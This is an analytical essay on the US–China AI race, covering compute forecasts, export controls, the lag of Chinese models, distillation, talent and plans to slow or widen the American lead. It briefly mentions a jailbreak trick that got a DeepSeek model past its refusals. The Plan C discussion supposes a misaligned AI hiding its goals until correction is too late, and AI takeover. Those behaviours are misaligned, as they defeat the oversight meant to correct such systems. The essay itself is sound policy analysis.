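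Epoch AI's newer estimates suggest that China will need longer to catch up in compute. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times as many as this year. Nvidia should be making close to 100 million a year by 2028. Even if its output then stopped growing, it would still be roughly six to eight times Huawei's in 2030. The United States now looks unlikely to lose its lead in compute by 2030.

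But after 2028 the trend favors China. Its memory makers will have had time to expand, and Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in 2030, which would let it fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. The countries with EUV machines may run short of them. Europe 2031 forecasts that world AI compute, measured by power use, will grow by only about a quarter in 2031, whereas it now more than doubles each year. If American compute grew by a quarter each year and Chinese compute doubled, China would close a tenfold gap in about five years. Electricity would also matter more by then, since both countries would have far more chips to power.

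An earlier version of the Europe 2031 forecast described the AI Futures Project's newer assumption that China's share of world compute will rise from 11% in 2026 to about 16% by the end of the decade. Europe 2031 said the US share would fall from 87% to 84%. On these figures, the US advantage over China in compute would shrink from about eightfold to about fivefold, which would still leave the United States well ahead.

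The date a superhuman AI researcher arrives therefore affects the race more than small errors in estimates of each country's current share of compute. If it arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, it will come just after Huawei has used up its foreign memory and before Chinese factories can replace it. If it takes until the mid-2030s, because progress slows or governments agree to delay it, the United States can no longer count on a large advantage in compute.

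### Whether export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics argue that export controls give up a lasting advantage for a temporary one. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which can use the money and experience to build better chips. Nvidia's Huang made this argument for years, and US officials reached a similar conclusion before they approved H200 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. They hoped that selling China good but outdated chips would slow its push for independence.

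Some later events fit this argument. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Epoch AI also thinks the controls could help Huawei improve its software, one of its main weaknesses, because Chinese developers who have no alternative find and help fix its faults, much as American developers have done for Nvidia. Better software then attracts more developers. Epoch AI sees only the beginnings of this process and still puts Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's.

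Chris McGuire takes the opposite view in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The strongest evidence for this view is that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. It can raise its price by 60% and still sell everything it makes. More orders cannot increase its output much while it lacks memory and SMIC lacks EUV machines.

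Beijing's refusal of the H200s also weakens the case for selling them. The sales were supposed to slow China's push for independence by making Chinese companies less interested in domestic chips, but the Chinese government wanted those companies to buy from Huawei and kept most of the American chips out. Beijing might have been less determined to make its own chips if the export controls had never existed, but removing them now would probably not weaken that determination.

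A ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei customers, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines and memory limits what Huawei can make. Someone who accepts the critics' argument could therefore support selling older chips to China while keeping strict controls on equipment. But China would then have more compute during the next few years, when the AI Futures Project expects compute to matter most.

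## How far behind Chinese models are, and what keeps the gap small

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models three to seven months behind the best American ones. If compute alone determined the quality of a country's models, the gap would be more than a year under the compute shares assumed in *AI 2040*, even if China pooled most of its chips.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure the gap with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest open-weight models, and China's highest-scoring model at the end of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also open-weight. The lag of open-weight models is therefore a good approximation of China's lag.

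The most recent measurement, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score on September 1. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. Moonshot had offered access to the model since October 23, according to Inc. Russia, so the lag at launch was 52 days.

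These figures measure how long ago American models were as capable as China's are now. The lead in the scenarios is the time China still needs to match current American models, which can be longer. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 on the index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Over the summer, the top American score took almost three months to rise from 323 to 337. If Moonshot gained points at that rate, it would need about six months to reach 368. This estimate is rough, since points may be harder to gain at some levels than at others.

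Other general measures give similar lags. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, use Epoch AI's index and find an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used METR's data on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. The best closed models reached 8 to 12 hours. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

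Tests of particular skills often show a larger gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scores as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. AISI tested only its cybersecurity skills and put it four to seven months behind.

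### Why the measurements disagree

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, and their results show how much the measured gap depends on the test. The table also includes a comparison from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | US model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
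| All of CAISI's tests | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI's cybersecurity tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's longer cybersecurity exercises | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |

The Decoder explains that AISI's short tasks are 70 separate problems in fields such as cryptography and web security. GLM-5.2 does worse than American models on the longer exercises, which require a model to keep working toward a goal. CAISI finds GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general, but Epoch AI finds open-weight models further behind in cybersecurity.

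Developers can also raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar questions, and the benchmark's own questions can end up in the training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are secret. American companies can train for public benchmarks too, so the larger lag on private ones suggests that open-weight developers do it more or gain more from it. The private benchmarks may also happen to test skills at which open-weight models are weaker.

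A company that publishes its own results can choose flattering tests. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, the model it announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. On Raschka's index, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

Rankings change when testers replace old benchmarks with harder ones. In Mozilla's data, which end on September 1, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at 18 points in late November, 47 against 65, but a week later EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it at 11 to 12. The gap grew partly because American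 models improved and partly because a new version of the index includes tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as measures of how often a model makes things up.

Future cybersecurity comparisons will also be harder to interpret. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. A low score would therefore partly reflect the company's caution.

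These measures all leave out unreleased models. OpenAI recently published a chart of how well its models predict text before further training. It includes an internal model that is ahead of GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to find flaws in important software. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had warned in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was similarly capable of attacking software without human help. They work at Anthropic, which favors strict regulation of open-weight models, but CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 and found it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

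*AI 2027* put DeepCent six months behind in mid-2026, counting unreleased models. Public Chinese models from that summer were about three to six months behind American ones, depending on the test. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the real gap also depends on how much longer American companies hold theirs back. Nobody outside the companies knows that difference, but if it was two months, the real gap was about five to eight months, which is close to the forecast.

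The estimates disagree on whether the gap is growing. AISI's range is four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for earlier open-weight models, while Epoch AI's average rose slightly between 2025 and 2026. On yaroslavvb's chart, the gap shrank from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. Individual releases move these figures by several months, so one good or bad season for Chinese companies does not establish a trend.

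### Following takes less compute than leading

A company at the frontier has to run the experiments that fail. A follower can skip many of them once it knows which approach worked, and sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. The follower can use its limited compute to repeat the successful experiment.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored the same on Epoch AI's index as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 was trained with about an eighth as much compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 used about an eleventh of the training compute, but marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

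These estimates cover training but not the experiments that came before it, so they are not either company's total spending. American companies can also build cheap models that are almost as good as frontier models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, used less compute than Kimi K2.5 and scored only slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chinese models are therefore cheap partly because their developers are following others, and American companies get the same advantage when they follow their own larger models.

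Much of what trailing companies need to know also spreads through papers, products and staff changing jobs. The AI Futures Project notes that companies question the researchers they hire about their former employers' technical secrets. It thinks American companies take ideas from Chinese ones too, and from each other.

Open-weight releases spread knowledge faster. A company that downloads a rival's model can examine how the rival built it, run experiments on it and train it further. When DeepSeek or Zhipu publishes a model, Moonshot can learn from it within days. This gives China some of the benefits that merging its AI companies into one national project would bring. American companies can study the same weights. This exchange may slow, because since October 16 the Chinese government has required companies to register exports of some AI technology, including open-weight models. Weights that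 were already public are exempt.

Chinese and American developers also train their models on much the same text. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep outside companies from collecting their data. Chinese developers therefore rely mostly on the Western internet. This overlap removes one possible cause of a large gap and weakens the claim that China's population and surveillance give it a decisive advantage in data.

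### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer that is behind sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The answers are most useful if they include the reasoning, because the model being trained then learns how to solve a problem as well as what the solution is.

Copying the leader's answers can save a follower a great deal of work. Companies now improve models largely through post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. In one common method, the model attempts a hard problem many times, and the company rewards the attempts that succeed. A follower can collect the successful answers without having to run the failed attempts. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will take up 55% of OpenAI's and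 Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, compared with about 5% in early 2024. The more compute the leader uses for post-training, the more a follower can save by copying the results.

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation, and of using Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from sale to China. It suggested it might impose sanctions or stop American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on the rise of open-weight models. More than 200 companies soon signed a letter against restricting open models. American developers treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it is unclear how copyright applies to AI models.

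Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much it contributes, but the timing of one release suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first American model to reach K3.1 Pro's level. To distill Fable 5.1, Moonshot would have had to collect its answers, train on them and test the result in that time. It could more easily have learned from earlier American models, but those scored lower than K3.1 Pro, so some of K3.1 Pro's performance would then have come from Moonshot's own work.

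Distillation also has limits, because a follower can copy only models it can access and learns most about the kinds of problems it asks about. American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defenses in October. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with the hidden reasoning. If these defenses work, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall further behind. The new limits on renting chips abroad could have the same effect, so the two causes will be hard to separate. Zhipu has reportedly already delayed releases because it has fewer chips.

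### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

A thief can steal the weights of unreleased models, and the files are small for something so expensive. The published version of Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

Stolen weights lose their value quickly. If a spy had stolen Claude Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026, then five months later anyone could have downloaded a model that scored higher on Raschka's index. The thief would also need chips. Mozilla recommends at least 64 to serve Kimi K3, and a company would need many thousands more to do large-scale AI research with a stolen model. Theft is most valuable to a country that already has plenty of compute and can use the model at once, as China does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

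Algorithmic secrets, such as a better way to train a model, stay useful for longer than a model's weights because they improve every later model. They are also harder to protect. A company can restrict access to its weights and watch for large amounts of data leaving its data centers, but its researchers have to know how the models work in order to improve them, and any of them can take that knowledge to a new employer.

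The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security quickly, but not enough to stop leaks by 2027 or 2028. Its claim that everyone steals from everyone includes legal hiring and reading as well as espionage, so it doesn't show how much China gains from theft alone. The White House's accusations against Moonshot were about model outputs and chips, not stolen weights. Ordinary imitation can explain much of why the gap is small, so a small gap is weak evidence of successful spying.

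### Whether talent can make up for chips

China has about four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many STEM PhDs. Many readers of *AI 2027* thought this would let Chinese companies overcome their shortage of chips.

The AI Futures Project replied that even if China gained a two- to fourfold advantage in talent, it would hardly matter. It mainly cited its own estimate that a shortage of compute for experiments would limit the speedup from even a thousandfold increase in talent to 25-fold. It also mentioned that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

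The estimate does not support such a strong conclusion. A thousandfold increase in talent is about ten doublings. If every doubling helps equally, each one has to speed up research by about 38% to produce a 25-fold gain, so four times as much talent would make research 1.9 times as fast. If doubling both talent and compute doubles the speed, the leading US project's 2.8- to 3.8-fold compute advantage in *AI 2040* would make its research 1.7 to 2 times as fast. A fourfold advantage in talent could roughly cancel that.

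The effect of more researchers is probably smaller, because part of the 25-fold gain comes from making every researcher as good as the best. But if two rivals are only a few months apart, the one behind does not need a 25-fold difference to take the lead. OpenAI's budget is also weak evidence. A company may spend less on researchers because there are few good ones to hire, even if each matters a great deal.

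The argument is more convincing if China does not have the talent advantage. The available figures suggest that it does not, because a large part of the AI talent it educates works in the United States. According to research that Qian cites, 87 of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

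Leading Chinese companies are also much smaller. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Their researchers have less compute for trying out new ideas, so the shortage of chips makes it harder to recruit people as well as to train models.

Some prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian considers these cases exceptions and concludes that AI talent still flows from China to the United States, despite concerns about the American immigration climate.

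That conclusion is less certain for younger researchers. People who had settled in the United States by 2019 may be more likely to stay than students who graduate now and face different visa rules and better jobs at home. The retention figure also leaves out everyone who never went abroad, and DeepSeek's success suggests that China can train excellent researchers itself. A decline in new arrivals would take years to affect the top ranks of researchers, but it could matter a great deal if superintelligence does not arrive until the 2030s.

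### What DeepSeek and Kimi show

According to the AI Futures Project, DeepSeek had both skilled researchers and a lot of compute. Early reports claimed that DeepSeek had trained its R1 model for $6 million, which seemed to refute the view that compute decides the race. But the project cites a later analysis that put the company's real cost closer to $1.6 billion, and notes that DeepSeek bought many of its chips just before the export controls took effect. It also found that American models of the time probably offered better performance for their price.

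Kimi K3 is a harder case, because Moonshot released it almost four years after the first controls. It had 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), by far the most of any open-weight model. The newsletter Interconnects judged that Moonshot was competing closely with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources". R1 had stood out because DeepSeek moved to reasoning models faster than many American companies, while Moonshot succeeded by doing known things well, such as preparing data and designing the model.

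K3 is good evidence that skilled people who know what they are trying to build can make up for a large shortage of compute, provided Moonshot built it without banned chips or Anthropic's work. If the White House is right that K3's quality comes partly from both, the model is weaker evidence of Chinese talent.

Alibaba offers a cleaner comparison, because in July 2025 it released a version of Qwen3 that used about as much training compute as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out 11 days later. Qwen3 scored five points higher on Epoch AI's index. This gives no sign that Alibaba's researchers are worse than OpenAI's, though it does not prove that they are better, since the margins of error overlap and OpenAI's model is smaller and cheaper to run.

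The AI Futures Project expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028, and so far it has. But these cases show that the group underestimated how much talent helps a follower. Discovering a new method takes many experiments, so a shortage of compute slows it down, but reproducing a known one takes fewer experiments and a lot of skill, which Chinese companies have.

### Whether a follower can overtake

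A company that only copies cannot get ahead, because it has nothing to copy once it draws level. It would need its own discoveries, and Chinese companies do make some. They have already passed individual American companies. In July 2026, Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* rated GLM-5.2 above anything Google then offered for tasks that a model carries out on its own, such as creating software. However, no Chinese model has taken first place in the general comparisons, and even R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure.

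A simple extrapolation suggests that China will catch up soon, but this forecast is fragile. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would draw level in roughly a year. But Mozilla's data predate the newest American models and the new limits on renting chips, and Tom's Hardware now expects the gap to grow to as much as nine months.

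American companies may also be moving toward progress that is harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. They also have more revenue to invest. OpenAI's chart shows little improvement in text prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of its progress in those years came from post-training, which a rival can partly copy by distillation. Since GPT-5.3, OpenAI's models have become much better at predicting text. A rival probably cannot reproduce that improvement from a model's answers alone and has to pay for the training.

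The gap would change most if American companies stopped releasing their best models and used them only for research. Chinese companies would then have no outputs from those models to distill and few papers to read, just as AI was speeding up the leader's research. They would have to rely on their own research, theft and former employees of American companies. If American companies slowed their research but kept selling their best models, Chinese companies could close most of the gap by copying. After that, their progress would depend on their own discoveries and chips.

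## What the leading side can do alone: widen the lead, spend it, or slow first

The United States does not need China's consent to tighten export controls, pause its own AI projects or regulate its own companies. Some people want the American lead to be as large as possible. Others would use it to do safety work, or would slow down now because they believe China would too.

### Widening the lead

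In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic argued for a larger lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two situations that could exist in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming the economy.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. China cannot match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, and Washington uses its advantage as leverage in talks with Beijing.

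In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, which makes up for its slightly weaker models. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centers around the world. They can spare older chips for export because Chinese companies use American chips they have bought, smuggled or rented.

Anthropic wants the US government to bring about the first situation by:

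- funding better enforcement against chip smuggling, closing Chinese access to foreign data centers, and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment;
- making clear in law that distilling American models without permission is illegal, and helping companies share information about attempts;
- promoting American chips and models abroad, and speeding up the use of AI at home.

It argues that if Chinese rivals are close behind, companies will test their models less before release and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick to get past refusals, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about people misusing AI, so they are weak evidence of which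 country is more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

Anthropic would benefit from all of these measures, which would hold back competitors that sell cheaper models, protect its own models from copying and help it find customers abroad. Its claims about the chip supply are easy to check, and its estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 is close to Epoch AI's. Its claim that a larger lead would make American companies more careful is harder to verify.

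A lead of 12 to 24 months would be far larger than the three to seven months that most tests found in 2026. Under the shares assumed in *AI 2040*, a pooled Chinese project would be 14 to 17 months behind in compute. That gap alone could produce the larger lead, but only if the United States stopped most copying, and the measures against copying do not cover published papers, hiring or the knowledge that a method works. Washington did not restrict renting chips abroad until November 2026, so it is too early to tell how much difference that makes.

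In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the think tank IFP says it wants the United States to widen its lead. It hopes this would give the country time to manage the risks of AI and a stronger position in negotiations. But it also recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

### Objections to a larger lead

A rival that is falling behind may become more dangerous. The forum essay *please don't win the ai race* argues that pushing to win would be disastrous for Americans even if their superintelligence stayed under control. In its example, an American president who expected China to have superintelligence a year before the United States would probably consider sabotage or war. China's leaders could reason the same way if the United States were ahead.

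A larger lead could strengthen this motive, because a country that is two years behind rather than three months can no longer hope to win through research and has to find another way. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It may do so once the United States has it, but China's strongest reason to act comes earlier, while its forces can still do great damage.

Anthropic also rejects the idea that one side can reach a point where it has won for good. If Anthropic is right, China has less reason to attack in desperation, but the United States gains less from being first.

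The winner might also abuse its power at home. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that a president cannot use nuclear weapons to win an internal political struggle, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective for that purpose. Anthropic wants democracies to lead because authoritarian governments would use AI for repression, but a larger lead over China does not help keep the American government democratic.

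The United States might also use a larger lead to go faster. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, so American companies are evidently not giving up much of it to be more cautious. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal because the country that is ahead tends to think things are fine. A government that widens the lead for safety would therefore have to decide in advance what would make it slow down.

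### Plans B, C and D

*AI 2040* has a new president choose among five plans in 2029. The recommended one, Plan A, is a verified slowdown agreed with China. Under Plan S, governments shut down frontier AI development. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S but thinks a shutdown agreement would be unstable. The other three plans do not depend on an agreement.

| Plan | What the United States does | How long it could pause |
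|---|---|---|
| D, the default | Lets its companies race through an intelligence explosion | No planned pause |
| C, "burn the lead" | Regulates and slows down, but never enough for China to get ahead | A few months |
| B | Does the same, and sabotages Chinese AI to gain more time | Perhaps 10 months with a six-month lead |

The 10 months in the last row is the time China would need to make six months of progress if sabotage slowed it by 40%, as American cyberattacks do in *AI 2027*. According to *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, the project used letter names such as Plan B internally before it published *AI 2040*. An older version of Plan B aimed for a lead of at least a year, which the United States would then spend on alignment research done by AI.

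Short scenarios in *AI 2040* describe what happens under each of these plans. In them, the United States and China negotiate but fail to reach a deal because the United States will not let China verify American compliance.

Greenblatt and Larsen have written rough notes, summarized in the forum post *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, on how a responsible company should use its lead under Plan C. They assume that the company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its nearest competitor, American or foreign, and that its leaders will accept a delay of several months.

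The company keeps improving its AI until the AI can take over both AI research and safety research. Then the company stops improving the AI's general capabilities and works on making it trustworthy. Waiting until this point lets the company get much more safety work done in each month of the pause. If the company succeeds, it hands the management of further research to the AI. It uses most of its lead for the pause but saves some, because the AI will also need time to proceed carefully. For example, a company with a six-month lead might pause for five months and leave one for the AI.

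If the leader waits to pause, each month of the pause uses up more of its lead, and it has to keep control of a more dangerous AI until the pause begins. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of that danger to have more time at the end. Even so, they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

Kokotajlo also doubts that a few months would be enough. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. A misaligned AI might also hide its goals until it is too late to correct them, so developers cannot rely on finding and fixing each mistake. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year. Plan C therefore works only if alignment is much easier than its authors expect, as it is in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

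Greenblatt and Larsen also mention a more drastic choice. A company could stop improving its AI, let competitors pass it, and put all its resources into safety research that it would give to whoever was ahead. They think that chief executives would almost certainly refuse and that the new leader might not use the research.

### Merging the American projects

A US company that pauses alone can lose first place to another US company long before China catches up. If the government merges the US projects, the merged project can use almost all of the US lead over China to pause.

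Merging also concentrates compute. Based on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a complete merger would give one project about four to five times as much compute as the leading US project has alone. During the pause, the merged project could use the extra compute for safety research. Afterward, the compute would help it pull ahead again, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending.

The main danger of a centralized project is that a few people would control nearly all of the country's advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a separate team estimate the risk of catastrophe at every checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks do not assess their own work. It also calls for response plans in case someone steals the model weights, a foreign government threatens an attack, or insiders try to seize power. These safeguards work only if the people running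 the project follow them.

Kokotajlo opposes any monopoly or oligopoly on AI and has proposed that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee the president's decisions about it. Beijing could also see a merger as the start of an attempt to dominate the world.

Washington could get part of the benefit of a merger by making every US company slow down by the same amount. No company would then have to fear losing first place to a domestic rival, and no single project would control all the compute. But a common rule would not give the leader the extra compute it might need to recover after a pause. It is therefore more attractive than a merger if the American lead is secure, but less useful if China is close behind.

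### Slowing down first

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. About a week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered tentative proposals for controlling the pace in the United States alone. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require US companies to slow down, with almost no preparation.

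*AI 2040* puts the agreement with China first. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the plan, objects to this in his essay *Selective Optimism*. He doubts that the race with China will dominate AI policy and thinks domestic issues may influence it more in both countries. Ngo also calls the plan an optimistic forecast and finds it hard to tell which parts are recommendations and which are there for realism.

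Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he basically agrees with the criticism of the race framing. He now thinks *AI 2040* too easily accepted the view that the United States cannot regulate AI until China does, even though much of the American public already wants strict regulation whatever other countries do. He said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then see what China does. If China raced ahead recklessly, Washington would propose the verified deal.

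In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz defends the original framing. He also dislikes talk of a race, but expects most readers to dismiss a plan that ignores how much the two governments distrust each other. This is a reason to mention the race when presenting the plan to officials, but it does not show that the United States has to wait for China.

Kokotajlo's main suggestion, which he calls tentative, is to limit how companies use their compute. He estimates that they now use perhaps half of it for research and training. His rule would lower that share to 20% and leave 80% for serving customers. Officials could check this without understanding the research, and customers would pay a little less because companies would have more compute to serve them. He guesses that AI progress would slow by 25 or 50%.

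A simple calculation supports that guess. The rule would cut research compute from 50% of the total to 20%, a 60% reduction. If researchers and experiments matter equally, algorithms improve in proportion to the square root of research compute, so their progress would slow by 37%. Companies would also have 60% less compute for training. If their compute doubles every nine months, they would need about a year to return to the present amount.

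The rule would have to count a company's use of AI agents for its own research as research. Otherwise the company could keep automating its research and report the agents as customers.

### Would slowing the United States slow China?

Kokotajlo expects China to catch up only a little under such a rule because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress. Chinese companies copy public products, distill American models and, he assumes, receive secrets from spies inside every leading US company. He thinks slowing American AI may be the most effective way to slow Chinese AI.

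*America First* points to a tension in the usual case against slowing down alone, which is that China would overtake the United States. Some people who make this case also say that Chinese companies cannot make much progress without American technology. Anthropic, for instance, attributes the narrow American lead to Chinese talent, gaps in export controls and distillation. To the extent that distillation keeps the lead narrow, slower frontier development in the United States would give Chinese companies less to copy.

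Chinese companies would not slow down immediately, though, because they could still copy what American companies had already built. Suppose China is five months behind and both countries are progressing at the same pace. If American progress falls to 63% of that pace and China's doesn't change, China catches up in about 14 months. Catching up would probably take longer, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

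After that, China would depend on its own research. With the compute shares in *AI 2040*, a Chinese project that pooled two-thirds of the country's compute would have between a quarter and just over a third as much compute as the leading US project. If its researchers were equally good, then by the same square-root rule it would improve algorithms 51 to 60% as fast as the US project does now. The US project under Kokotajlo's limit would be slightly faster, at 63% of its current speed.

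Kokotajlo's claim is therefore plausible for a moderate slowdown. But China might catch up more than he expects, because the lead could shrink to almost nothing within about a year. The United States would also have little room to slow further. If American companies stopped completely, China could overtake them even at half its present speed.

These figures leave out AI's contribution to research, which could speed up either country. They also assume that China pools its compute, which it has not done. As long as several Chinese companies compete for chips, each would probably progress more slowly than a pooled effort would.

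Zhipu's GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese companies do not depend completely on American models. It rivals Claude Mythos Preview at attacking software, and Zhipu could not easily have distilled Mythos Preview because so few organizations could use it. But Zhipu may have learned from Claude Fable 5, which had been public since June, so this is weak evidence of what Zhipu could do alone.

According to Greenblatt and Larsen's notes, slowing down early would have almost no downside if American security were poor, China's progress came mostly from leaked models and methods, and US companies coordinated with one another. American companies could then advance only as fast as China would on its own, and have more time for safety before AI took over the research.

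This argument would be weaker if security were good, because Chinese companies would rely more on their own work. But the United States would probably also have a larger lead to spend. The United States loses the most by slowing down alone if China is already close behind and can make rapid progress by itself.

An American slowdown could also affect whether China agrees to slow down. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. They might change their minds if they came to fear misaligned AI or realized that the United States would stay ahead. A slowdown could make them more afraid of misaligned AI by showing that Washington takes the danger seriously enough to give something up. But it could also lead them to believe they can catch up, which would make a deal less attractive.

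### Smuggled chips and a later deal

Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely. They may have made China more suspicious of American proposals, although he notes that the two countries would be rivals anyway. His main concern is that the controls have led to smuggling, and that even the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are.

Suppose both governments wanted to limit AI development. China would declare its chips, and the United States would point out that many smuggled ones were missing. Chinese officials might honestly answer that they could not find them. American officials would suspect a secret project, and the deal could fail although both sides wanted it. Kokotajlo said that, for this purpose, it matters more that the Chinese government knows where the chips are than that the American government does.

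Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of smuggled compute differ by about twice the computing power that xAI had at the end of 2025.

Beijing may know about smuggled American chips that Washington doesn't, since smugglers mainly hide from US investigators. But the chips' owners may have reason to hide them from Beijing too, because China's government has pressed companies to use Chinese chips and kept most H200s out of the country. Beijing could offer an amnesty to owners who register their chips. Doing so before negotiations would be easier than explaining missing chips during them.

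Kokotajlo has no strong opinion on what to do about the controls, but leans toward either enforcing them properly or repealing them. Anthropic also wants stricter enforcement, so a policy meant to widen the lead could make a later agreement easier to verify.

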